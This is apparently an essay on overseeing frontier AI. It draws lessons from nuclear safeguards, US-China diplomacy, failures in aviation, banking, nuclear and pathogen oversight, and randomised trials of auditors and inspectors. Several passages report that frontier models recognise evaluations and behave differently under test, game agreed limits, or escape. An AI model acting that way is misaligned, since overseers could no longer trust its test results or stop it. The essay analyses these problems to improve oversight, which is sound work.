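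Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into weapon components, assuming it has already built and tested everything else. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The agency normally aims to detect a diversion within one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for uranium that would need further enrichment. Inspectors can therefore visit a store of spent fuel less often than a store of separated plutonium. Longer intervals may be acceptable in countries where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared material.

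Even meeting these goals does not always leave time to act. The agency estimates that a prepared state could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days, so if inspectors took a month to detect a diversion, the plutonium could already be in a finished bomb.

AI has no significant quantity because nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, and the amount falls as methods improve. If plutonium's significant quantity fell at the rate Scher and colleagues use for computation, it would drop from 8 kg to about 100 grams in four years. Inspectors can also detect missing plutonium by weighing the stock, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. AI has no agreed conversion time either. A developer might need weeks to turn a finished model into something dangerous, or might only need to give it internet access.

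Regulators could still set a provisional amount and time. If they chose 10^26 operations and a site had 100,000 H100s, the conversion time would be the 23 days calculated above, and monitors would have to detect a violation early enough to stop it within that period. But 23 days is only the time needed to complete a run of that size. The agency can link its figures to an actual weapon because it knows the physical properties of plutonium, but no similar knowledge links 10^26 operations to a catastrophe.

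### When a state refuses

The IAEA cannot force a state to admit its inspectors. Its board can report a state to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in December 2002, announced the next month that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Other governments had years of warning but failed to prevent the test.

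The agency also has the least access to the states with the most nuclear weapons. According to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France accept checks only at selected facilities under voluntary agreements, and can withdraw material from those checks. India, Israel and Pakistan accept checks only on specified items. An AI agreement would need its strictest inspections in the United States and China, which build most frontier models.

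Barnett prefers the precedent of the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspection of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The treaties show that rivals can accept inspectors when both expect to benefit. But each side already had thousands of warheads, so hiding a few would not have changed the balance much, while one secret training run might give a country a decisive lead.

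Scher and colleagues propose an agreement governed by an executive council, with the United States and China as its first members. The council would approve special inspections of suspicious sites, and its decisions would need consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own data centres. The other would then have to rely on its own satellites and spies. The head of the agreement's technical body could tighten the computation limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

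If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomatic pressure and sanctions and could then disrupt its AI development. Barnett says extreme cases might require military force. Sanctions would rarely change a government's mind within 23 days, and attacking a nuclear-armed state's data centres could start a war that does more irreversible harm than the training run. Enforcement is therefore most credible against smaller states and companies. Between the United States and China, the agreement would last only as long as both preferred it to a race.

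### A preserved choice or a system of control

Supporters argue that this infrastructure keeps open the option of restricting chips later, which a government can do only if it knows where they are. Barnett adds that steering AI development, for example by requiring certain safety methods, would need much the same monitoring as halting it. On this view, people who disagree about the risk of extinction could still agree to register large clusters.

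Critics object that the same infrastructure would let governments watch and control a technology that most of the economy uses. O'Gara and colleagues, who favour research on hardware mechanisms, warn that careless designs could increase state surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. The full agreement would also track researchers and give two governments vetoes over who may train a large model anywhere. Other countries would be subject to rules they had little power to change.

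Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse the system, but argue that the present course is worse because a private company might build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. This argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and its builders could control it. If it is decades away, the agreement would concentrate power now to prevent a concentration that might never occur. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards. These would work better for a register of large data centres than for limits on research, because those limits require officials to judge which ideas scientists may pursue.

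### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Critics also doubt that the great powers would sign such an agreement, and the public positions of the United States and China in late 2026 give that doubt some support. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). President Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on preventing AI security risks and to keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

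The two governments have been more willing to make limited agreements. In May they agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying they would also set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. In September they announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). This channel could help one government respond sooner when the other discovers an escaped agent, but only if the other chooses to report it.

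After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. The pledge places no limit on training and would be hard to verify. Petrie and colleagues say that even a monitoring chip inside a weapon might not help, because it is very hard to ensure that an army could not replace the chip during a war.

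Competition over chips may also weaken the main incentive in Belfield's plan, access to advanced chips. In November, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict China's access further, including to chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent said China had ordered few of the chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, the threat of losing American chips will matter much less to it, and inspectors will have a second supply chain to track.

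Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to accept a halt, and proposed starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The incident channel fits that approach. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They could agree to exchange the locations of their countries' largest civilian data centres, as Barnett recommends. This would not require either country to accept a cap on training or admit inspectors.

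## The record of nuclear, aviation, banking and pathogen oversight

Overseers in nuclear power, aviation, banking and pathogen research have for years or decades held powers similar to those described in the preceding sections, and official inquiries have examined what they did when something went wrong. Governments have not yet tried most of these designs on AI.

### Nuclear power: the hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

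The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has most of what supporters of AI licensing ask for. It licenses every commercial reactor, keeps its own inspectors at every operating plant, and can fine an operator or suspend or revoke its licence. Fees from the companies it regulates covered about $546 million of its $626 million budget in 2004, or 87%.

*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how this system nearly failed at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In March 2002, its owner, FirstEnergy, found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked from cracked tubes and eaten through six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held the water in, and it wasn't designed to withstand the pressure. If the lining had burst and the backup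 systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

The corrosion had gone on for at least four years, and the NRC's resident inspectors knew about several signs of it. Before 1998 the plant's air coolers seldom needed cleaning, but between late 1998 and May 2001 staff cleaned boric acid out of them 28 times. Acid clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown one inspector photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the lid in 2000. The inspector did not remember them, and told GAO he would not have thought them significant at the time.

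The inspectors did not know what the deposits could mean, so they did not fully report them to NRC specialists who might have known. The agency's leak limit was also far too loose to help. It allowed one gallon a minute from unidentified sources, while the leak that caused the hole was probably about 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of that. The NRC carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer.

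The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the event was preventable. It found that the agency had accepted the industry's view of the cracking without independently checking several key assumptions. France and Japan took this type of cracking more seriously. France required extensive inspections at every refuelling, and Japan replaced the most vulnerable lids before finding any cracks in them.

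The NRC came close to shutting Davis-Besse a few months earlier. After dangerous cracks were found at a plant in South Carolina, the agency asked similar plants in August 2001 to inspect their tubes by the end of the year or explain why waiting was safe. An inspection meant shutting down the reactor, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its planned refuelling at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of December, then settled for a shutdown in mid-February. GAO found that officials thought they needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown for breaking the leakage rule, but nobody could get that proof without shutting the plant down. In its 28 years, the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, in 1987, after finding control-room staff asleep.

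The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the expense. Meserve (2003), writing as the NRC's chairman, called this finding incorrect. He said that the expert staff had unanimously judged the extra weeks safe, that the inspection found cracks within the range they had predicted, and that nobody then knew about the corrosion. He accepted that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner. His objection to hindsight is reasonable, because the staff were assessing the cracks and not the corrosion. But GAO found that the staff's own risk estimate exceeded the level the NRC generally accepts, and GAO thought even that estimate was too low.

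The NRC later estimated that the lid could have lasted 2 to 13 months beyond 16 February 2002. On the lower estimate, it could have failed about two weeks after the date FirstEnergy had originally asked for. Repairs and replacement electricity cost the company about $640 million over the two years the plant was shut. The NRC was not satisfied until 2009 that FirstEnergy had fixed the organisational problems behind the incident.

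### Aviation: Boeing's engineers as the regulator's eyes

Taxes on air travel fund most of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but the agency delegates much of aircraft certification to manufacturers' own engineers. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification to Boeing, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

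The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on a single sensor. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading set it off more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. On 10 March 2019, a faulty reading set it off repeatedly on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

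*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports the findings of an 18-month investigation by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the engineers acting for the FAA knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In 2016, an engineer acting for the FAA raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, both of which later contributed to the crashes, but the FAA did not hear about these concerns.

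Not all of these omissions broke an FAA rule. A 2016 Boeing survey suggests one reason for them. Of the delegated engineers who responded, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the aircraft's tail surfaces further at low speed. Hours later, the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. The inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

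The FAA could have grounded the MAX after the first crash. An internal analysis in December 2018 estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came 132 days after the first. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

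Even then, the FAA struggled to stay independent of Boeing. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced an FAA simulator test of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure, part of the process for returning the aircraft to service. DeFazio and Larsen (2022), who had led the House inquiry, complained in a letter to the inspector general that the FAA was still reluctant to consider civil penalties against Boeing.

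### Banking: problems on file

Silicon Valley Bank in California and Credit Suisse in Switzerland collapsed within ten days of each other in March 2023, after supervisors had documented serious problems at both.

FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, gets its funding from fees and levies on financial firms and much of its information from auditors whom the banks hire. In its own review in December 2023, FINMA counted 108 on-site inspections of Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022. The inspections led to 382 demands for action, 113 of them about high or critical risks. FINMA had also completed eleven enforcement proceedings against the bank since 2012. None of this restored customers' confidence, and they began large-scale withdrawals in October 2022. The following March, the government arranged an emergency takeover by UBS, the bank's main rival.

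FINMA argued that it had reached the limits of its legal powers. It could not fine a bank, and Swiss law made it hard to hold individual managers responsible. A parliamentary inquiry a year later faulted FINMA for relaxing the bank's capital requirements in 2017. FINMA could have withdrawn the bank's licence, but closing a bank of that size might have started the panic that supervision is supposed to prevent. FINMA therefore had many mild powers and one drastic one, with too little in between, like the agency in Ayres and Braithwaite's example that could only take a television station off the air.

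The Federal Reserve, which gets most of its income from interest on the bonds it holds, supervised Silicon Valley Bank together with California's state regulator. The Fed's review of the bank's failure, led by Michael Barr, then vice chair for supervision, found that the bank had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and that examiners had not fully appreciated how vulnerable it had become. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks. When its internal models showed too much exposure to interest rates, managers changed the models' assumptions instead of fully dealing with the risk.

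Examiners began preparing an enforcement agreement with Silicon Valley Bank in 2022 and were still working on it when the bank failed. Some told reviewers they had been pressed to gather more evidence before acting than they had in the past. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and had asked for another $100 billion by the next morning, when regulators closed the bank. Spending months on an agreement would have suited a slow decline, but it was too slow for a run that took less than two days.

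### Pathogen research: a review that few projects reached

Releasing a new virus resembles publishing model weights, since neither can be recalled once it has spread. In 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a procedure for reviewing such work in advance. A department panel would examine proposals for research reasonably expected to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", meaning one made more transmissible or more deadly.

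The panel had real influence, because few academic scientists can do such work without a grant. But it reviewed only projects referred by a funding agency that wanted to support them, usually the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and by early 2023 it had reviewed three. That January, the GAO found that the procedure gave funders no clear standard for what they could "reasonably" expect an experiment to create.

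Experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, which the NIH funded through the American nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance, never reached the panel. The NIH decided they fell outside the definition because nobody had shown that these viruses infected people. As a precaution, it told EcoHealth to report at once if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. The NIH later said EcoHealth had not promptly reported an experiment in which an altered virus made mice sicker. EcoHealth disputed this. EcoHealth also submitted a progress report nearly two years late. The NIH learned what had happened far too late to intervene. According to the agency, the viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source.

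The procedure also did not cover research done without federal money. In 2022, scientists at Boston University combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. The university said it did not need the NIH's clearance because federal grants had not directly paid for the experiments.

In May 2024, the White House published a policy on risky pathogen research that covered more pathogens than earlier rules and made scientists and their institutions responsible for flagging such work. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", ended that funding in countries such as China and Iran, and gave officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy. He also asked for a plan to cover research done without federal money. Officials had not replaced the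 policy when the deadline passed in September 2025.

Nobody has traced an outbreak to a project that the panel reviewed, but three projects are far too few to judge it by.

### What recurs

| Case | Who paid the overseer | What it could see | Who could stop the activity | Whether they used the power | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse | Mostly fees from the industry | Signs of corrosion, which inspectors on site did not understand | NRC | Drafted an order, then agreed to a later date | FirstEnergy found the hole before the lid failed |
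| 737 MAX | Mostly taxes on air travel; Boeing paid the delegated engineers | Mainly what Boeing and those engineers passed on | FAA | Only after the second crash | 346 deaths |
| Credit Suisse | Fees and levies from financial firms | Results of 108 inspections, and reports from auditors the bank paid | FINMA | Used milder powers, never withdrew the licence | Emergency takeover |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Mainly the Federal Reserve's own income | The bank's records and models | Federal Reserve and state regulator | Still preparing an enforcement agreement | The bank failed within two days |
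| Pathogen research | Government, which also funded the research | Proposals that funders referred | Government, by refusing money | Reviewed three projects in about five years | No known outbreak from a reviewed project |

All five overseers depended on the people they oversaw for much of their information, but better access would have helped some more than others. The FAA needed facts that Boeing's staff had and did not pass on. At Davis-Besse, the inspectors already had the facts but needed someone to explain what they meant. An embedded evaluator at an AI company could have the same problem as those inspectors. Access to every log is of little use to an evaluator who can't recognise a warning sign or quickly reach a specialist who can.

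The source of an overseer's budget explains less than one might expect. FINMA needed its banks' money and was slow to act, but so was the Federal Reserve, which did not need money from its banks. Money had its clearest effect on Boeing's delegated engineers, whose careers depended on the company they were checking. This favours the proposal by Rosenbacke and colleagues that no developer should pay its own supervisor, although five cases cannot show that the proposal would work.

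Several overseers waited because they thought they needed more proof. The NRC's August 2001 request had put the burden of proof on the operators, who had to inspect or justify waiting. Once FirstEnergy objected, the burden shifted to NRC staff. According to the inspector general, they had to explain why 31 December mattered more for safety than 1 January, and could not. An AI company could raise the same objection to almost any deadline for a safety test. One answer is to decide in advance what evidence justifies a stop and what happens if that evidence is missing. GAO recommended specific guidance for shutdown decisions, but the NRC replied that it already had enough.

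Narrow definitions kept some of the most dangerous matters from close review. The Wuhan experiments fell outside the meaning of one phrase, and the leak at Davis-Besse was well under the limit. Companies can also describe their work in ways that keep it outside a definition. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". An engineer acting for the FAA agreed with the plan. An AI developer could similarly describe a much more capable model as an update to one a regulator had already approved.

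### The limits of these cases

These cases were chosen because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often oversight fails. Successful inspections rarely lead to public inquiries. Finding that overseers left their strongest powers unused at a failed firm proves little if they also leave them unused at well-run firms. The NRC issued only one shutdown order in 28 years, perhaps because it was timid, or perhaps because the industry usually fixed its problems when asked.

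Aviation shows that studying only failures can be misleading. The Senate Commerce Committee cites FAA figures showing that US airline deaths per passenger fell by 95% in the 20 years before 2018. The FAA was already delegating work to manufacturers during those years, so delegation is compatible with a very good safety record, though this does not excuse how delegation worked on the 737 MAX.

Inquiries also benefit from hindsight. A nuclear plant's staff typically write several thousand reports a year about conditions that need attention. An inspector in 2000 had to choose among all of them, while an investigator who already knows about a hole in the reactor can pick out the reports about boric acid. Some of the investigators were also judging themselves or their opponents. FINMA concluded that it needed more powers, and the majority party's staff wrote the House report.

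A collection of successes has the opposite bias. Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty older mechanisms, almost all of which began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. They take this as support for letting one AI developer go first, but a list of mechanisms that people still recognise leaves out the single rules that companies quietly dropped.

These industries mostly learned from accidents they could survive, which is the most important difference from irreversible AI risks. After the corrosion at Davis-Besse, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*, the agency's managers endorsed 49 of 51 recommended changes, and GAO thought that similar corrosion was unlikely to recur soon. Congress reformed aircraft certification in December 2020, after two crashes. A regulator that discovers its weaknesses only after a dangerous model has spread worldwide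 could not use the lesson to prevent that harm.

### Six arrangements for overseeing AI

Rost makes a more direct comparison of six arrangements that already govern AI or that people often propose as models for governing it: US courts' use of sentencing algorithms, the FDA's regulation of medical devices, the EU's AI Act, the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UK's AI Security Institute, and the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. Rost rates each as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six standards from political theory, including whether outsiders can hold the decision-makers to account and whether anyone can correct or halt the system.

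The FDA does best, with one strained rating out of six. Sentencing algorithms and the AI Act have three strained ratings each, and the UK institute has four strained or failing ratings. The voluntary commitments are strained or failing on all six. Rost leaves the nuclear agency out of this ranking because the agency does not oversee AI.

The arrangements also differ in what keeps an overseer from seeing what it needs to. A sentencing algorithm is opaque because its maker keeps it secret, and a court could solve this by ordering disclosure. Disclosure does not help with frontier models that behave differently under test, and recent models detect evaluations up to 80% of the time. Under voluntary commitments, the company sets the standard, runs the test and interprets the result, with no outside overseer to receive the information.

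Rost identifies five features that go with better ratings, and finds a point at which each stops working:

- Agreeing changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices, fails when a system can game the agreed limits.
- Public testing tools, such as the UK institute's Inspect software, fail when the model recognises the tests and adapts to them.
- Several layers of authority make an arrangement more resilient, but add little if none of them can verify more than the others.
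- Compulsory incident reports fail when the organisation that reports is also the one in charge of the oversight.
- Physical inspection, the strength of nuclear safeguards, fails for AI capabilities, which nobody can count.

Rost also suggests that the power to correct a system depends more on good institutional design than on understanding it, because a regulator can order a shutdown without knowing how the machine works. This is true of legal authority, but the NRC had that authority at Davis-Besse and hesitated because it knew too little about the reactor's condition. Officials who cannot understand a model may be just as reluctant to halt it.

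The older cases also complicate Rost's claim that opacity changes in kind as systems become more capable than their overseers. Self-referential opacity, where the overseen organisation runs its own oversight, would count against this pattern by Rost's own test if it appeared around a simple system. Boeing's certification of the MAX comes close to such a case. Engineers could understand MCAS, but the people checking it for the FAA worked for the company that built it. The match is imperfect because the FAA kept the final decision and the MAX was not an AI system. Still, the case suggests that this kind of opacity can come from how a government arranges oversight, even when the technology is simple, and that a government could remove it by using checkers from outside the company.

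The ratings are tentative, since the person who designed the framework also gave all of them. Rost acknowledges that the most capable systems in the sample also have the newest and weakest institutions, so the comparison cannot show which of the two causes the poor ratings. Without the voluntary commitments, the trend largely disappears. Some ratings are also debatable. The voluntary commitments score better than the UK institute on the ability to correct a system, because companies can change their own models while the institute cannot order anyone to. That better score is strange because, under the commitments, nobody outside a company can stop it.

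Rost thinks the two observations most likely to hold up if others repeat the exercise are that models can undermine their own evaluations and that inspectors have no physical quantity to measure. Better funding or stronger legal powers would solve neither problem. A thorough examination would have revealed the hole in the lid at Davis-Besse, but it may not reveal what a frontier model can do.

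## Trials and statistical studies of auditors, inspectors and deadlines

Inquiries into failed oversight lack a comparison. Boeing paid the engineers who checked the 737 MAX for the FAA, but nobody can repeat the certification with engineers paid by someone else. In a randomised trial, researchers create a comparison by drawing lots to decide which firms get a new arrangement and which keep the old one. The two groups then differ only by chance at the start, so a large difference later is probably due to the arrangement.

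Economists have run trials on pollution auditors and factory inspectors, and political scientists have studied drug reviewers who work to deadlines. None of these studies tested AI oversight itself, but they did test choices often taken for granted in AI proposals, such as who pays the auditor, whether anyone repeats the audit, how freely inspectors choose their targets and how long a review may last.

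### Paying the auditor and repeating the audit

In Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, highly polluting factories must submit a yearly audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do in most audit markets. Factories typically paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), less than the cost of taking the required samples, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test an alternative. Their sample was 473 plants. For two years, about half of these, chosen by lottery, came under a scheme with four parts:

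- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the repeat readings earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but repeat readings showed that 59% of plants exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

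Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). This average depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. Similarly, an independent evaluator's report on an AI model may achieve little unless someone with the power to stop the developer is willing to use that power.

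The trial is the best evidence for having developers pay into a common fund for their supervisors, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose. But it tested all four parts as a package, so it cannot show that a common fund would work alone. Duflo and colleagues doubt that it would, because plants could still look for a lenient auditor. They also think auditors would probably pocket higher pay, or pass it back to the plant, if nobody checked their work. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus, but it was not randomly assigned.

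Random assignment would be harder for AI because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, whereas at least 34 audit firms took part in the trial each year. A new evaluator also needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest appointing auditors for more than a year where they need this kind of initial learning. But a long appointment could give the evaluator and the company time to become friendly.

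The practice of repeating a random sample of tests should be easier to copy for AI. A second team could rerun a fifth of an evaluator's tests on the same saved version of the model. This would expose an evaluator who skipped tests or invented results, but it would not expose a bad test. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, both teams will get the same reassuring result. The factory audits had a milder version of this problem, because managers knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day. Unannounced visits solve the problem for factories, but they would not solve it for a model that can recognise a test from its content.

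### Where inspectors should look

The same researchers and regulator also ran a trial that doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). Compliance rose only slightly. In an earlier version of the study, Duflo and colleagues reported that plants in this group were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking the rules, but inspectors were no more likely to find the extreme polluters.

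The inspectors already had a fair idea of who those polluters were. When they chose which plants to inspect, half of the plants got less than one visit a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. This estimate comes from a simulation based on the trial, so it is less certain than the trial's result. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

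Discretion is therefore only as good as the information behind it, as the NRC's misplaced trust in the owner of Davis-Besse showed.

A regulator could visit every frontier developer because there are so few, but its inspectors would have to choose which training runs, internal agents and test records to examine. The Gujarat results support letting experienced inspectors make most of those choices based on their suspicions. Random selection is better for rechecking auditors, because an auditor who can predict which readings someone will repeat can falsify the rest. An AI regulator could also choose a small share of its inspections at random to test whether its inspectors' suspicions are reliable.

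### Injuries, jobs and the cost of a visit

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that safety inspectors had chosen at random with 409 similar workplaces that had not been inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in injuries ran from about 2% to 18%, so the true effect could be small. The study found no evidence that these visits harmed sales, credit ratings, company survival or employment, though companies often argue that inspections lead to job losses.

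Despite its title, the study was not a full randomised trial. The researchers did not know which firms had been in the lottery but were not selected, so they had to choose the comparison group themselves. The US Department of Labor therefore rated the study's causal evidence as "moderate", but judged that inspections probably caused at least part of the improvement.

The same team later studied a federal lottery that covered 13,251 hazardous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that workplaces chosen for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over that year and the next three. The result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. About a fifth of the chosen workplaces were never inspected, and 24% of those not chosen were inspected in the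 following three years, which would have reduced the measured difference. The published article, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years, or 2.4 injuries, and that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many by choosing workplaces better.

An inspection cost the agency about $3,400. Depending on which estimate is right, the agency spent between $1,400 and $4,250 per serious injury prevented, which is cheap. But a 9% reduction in the risk of a permanent catastrophe would be a poor result, because most of the risk would remain. The findings on jobs are also weak evidence about licensing, because a factory can usually keep working during an inspection, whereas a developer waiting for a licence cannot release its model.

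### Deadlines for reviewers

A deadline limits the delay a review can cause, but it may also make reviewers careless. The FDA has worked to deadlines since 1992, when Congress let it collect fees from drug companies as part of a deal meant to speed up approvals. It now has six months to review the most important new drugs and ten for most others.

In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA found mistakes in their data. Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, accepted this but said the finding held after he corrected the mistakes and added newer data. He thought the agency's own records contained errors too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. According to Fierce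 Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*, 15% of the 88 drugs approved close to a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later received the most severe safety warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 others. These percentages represent about 13 drugs and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few of them would change the result noticeably.

Drugs were not randomly assigned to be approved just before the FDA's deadline. Reviewers may approve the plainly safe drugs early and debate the doubtful ones until the deadline. Those late approvals would then lead to more problems even if the deadline did not make reviewers less careful.

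Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, returned to the question with data from a longer period. They found that approvals cluster before deadlines and that the drugs approved then have more safety alerts, severe warnings and withdrawals. They suggest that deadlines cut short the last stage of a review, when officials settle how to warn doctors and patients about risks. They also point out that everyone notices a missed deadline at once, while the damage from a poor decision emerges slowly, if at all.

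Economists at the FDA disagreed again. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli say that the 2012 article contains clear data errors and leaves out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting for both, they found that the relationship was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Both sides had a stake in the answer, since Carpenter was defending his earlier work and the economists were defending their employer.

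*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) looks instead at informal deadlines, such as the end of the year. About 20% of drug approvals come in December, and drugs approved in such surges are associated with more harm to patients. This evidence is somewhat more convincing, because the calendar has little to do with how risky a drug is. But officials could still be leaving the difficult cases until December. Overall, the research makes it plausible that hurried reviews are worse, but doesn't establish how much worse.

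A deadline can be worthwhile even if it causes some mistakes. In the earlier worked example, halving the loss from delay, from 2 to 1, raises the value of a perfect review from 7.2 to 8.1. The deadline is then worthwhile unless rushing makes reviewers miss more than 18% of dangerous models.

The drug studies count safety warnings and withdrawals. Regulators can use these to correct a mistaken drug approval, but neither would be available to correct a mistake after an open-weight release. Any fixed period for reviewing AI models, such as the 30 days in the US government's 2026 framework, should therefore allow an extension when reviewers can name a specific unresolved danger.

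### Harms too rare to count

All of these studies measured something that happens often. The researchers in Gujarat collected thousands of pollution readings and could return to a plant to take more. Serious injuries are common enough to count, yet a study of more than 13,000 workplaces left some doubt about whether inspections reduced them.

Suppose each frontier developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a new form of oversight would halve it. A trial would need about 90,000 company-years of data to detect that difference reliably. With 20 developers, that would take 4,500 years, and nearly 70 catastrophes would happen in that time. A much shorter trial would almost certainly record no catastrophes in either group, which would give no evidence about whether the oversight worked.

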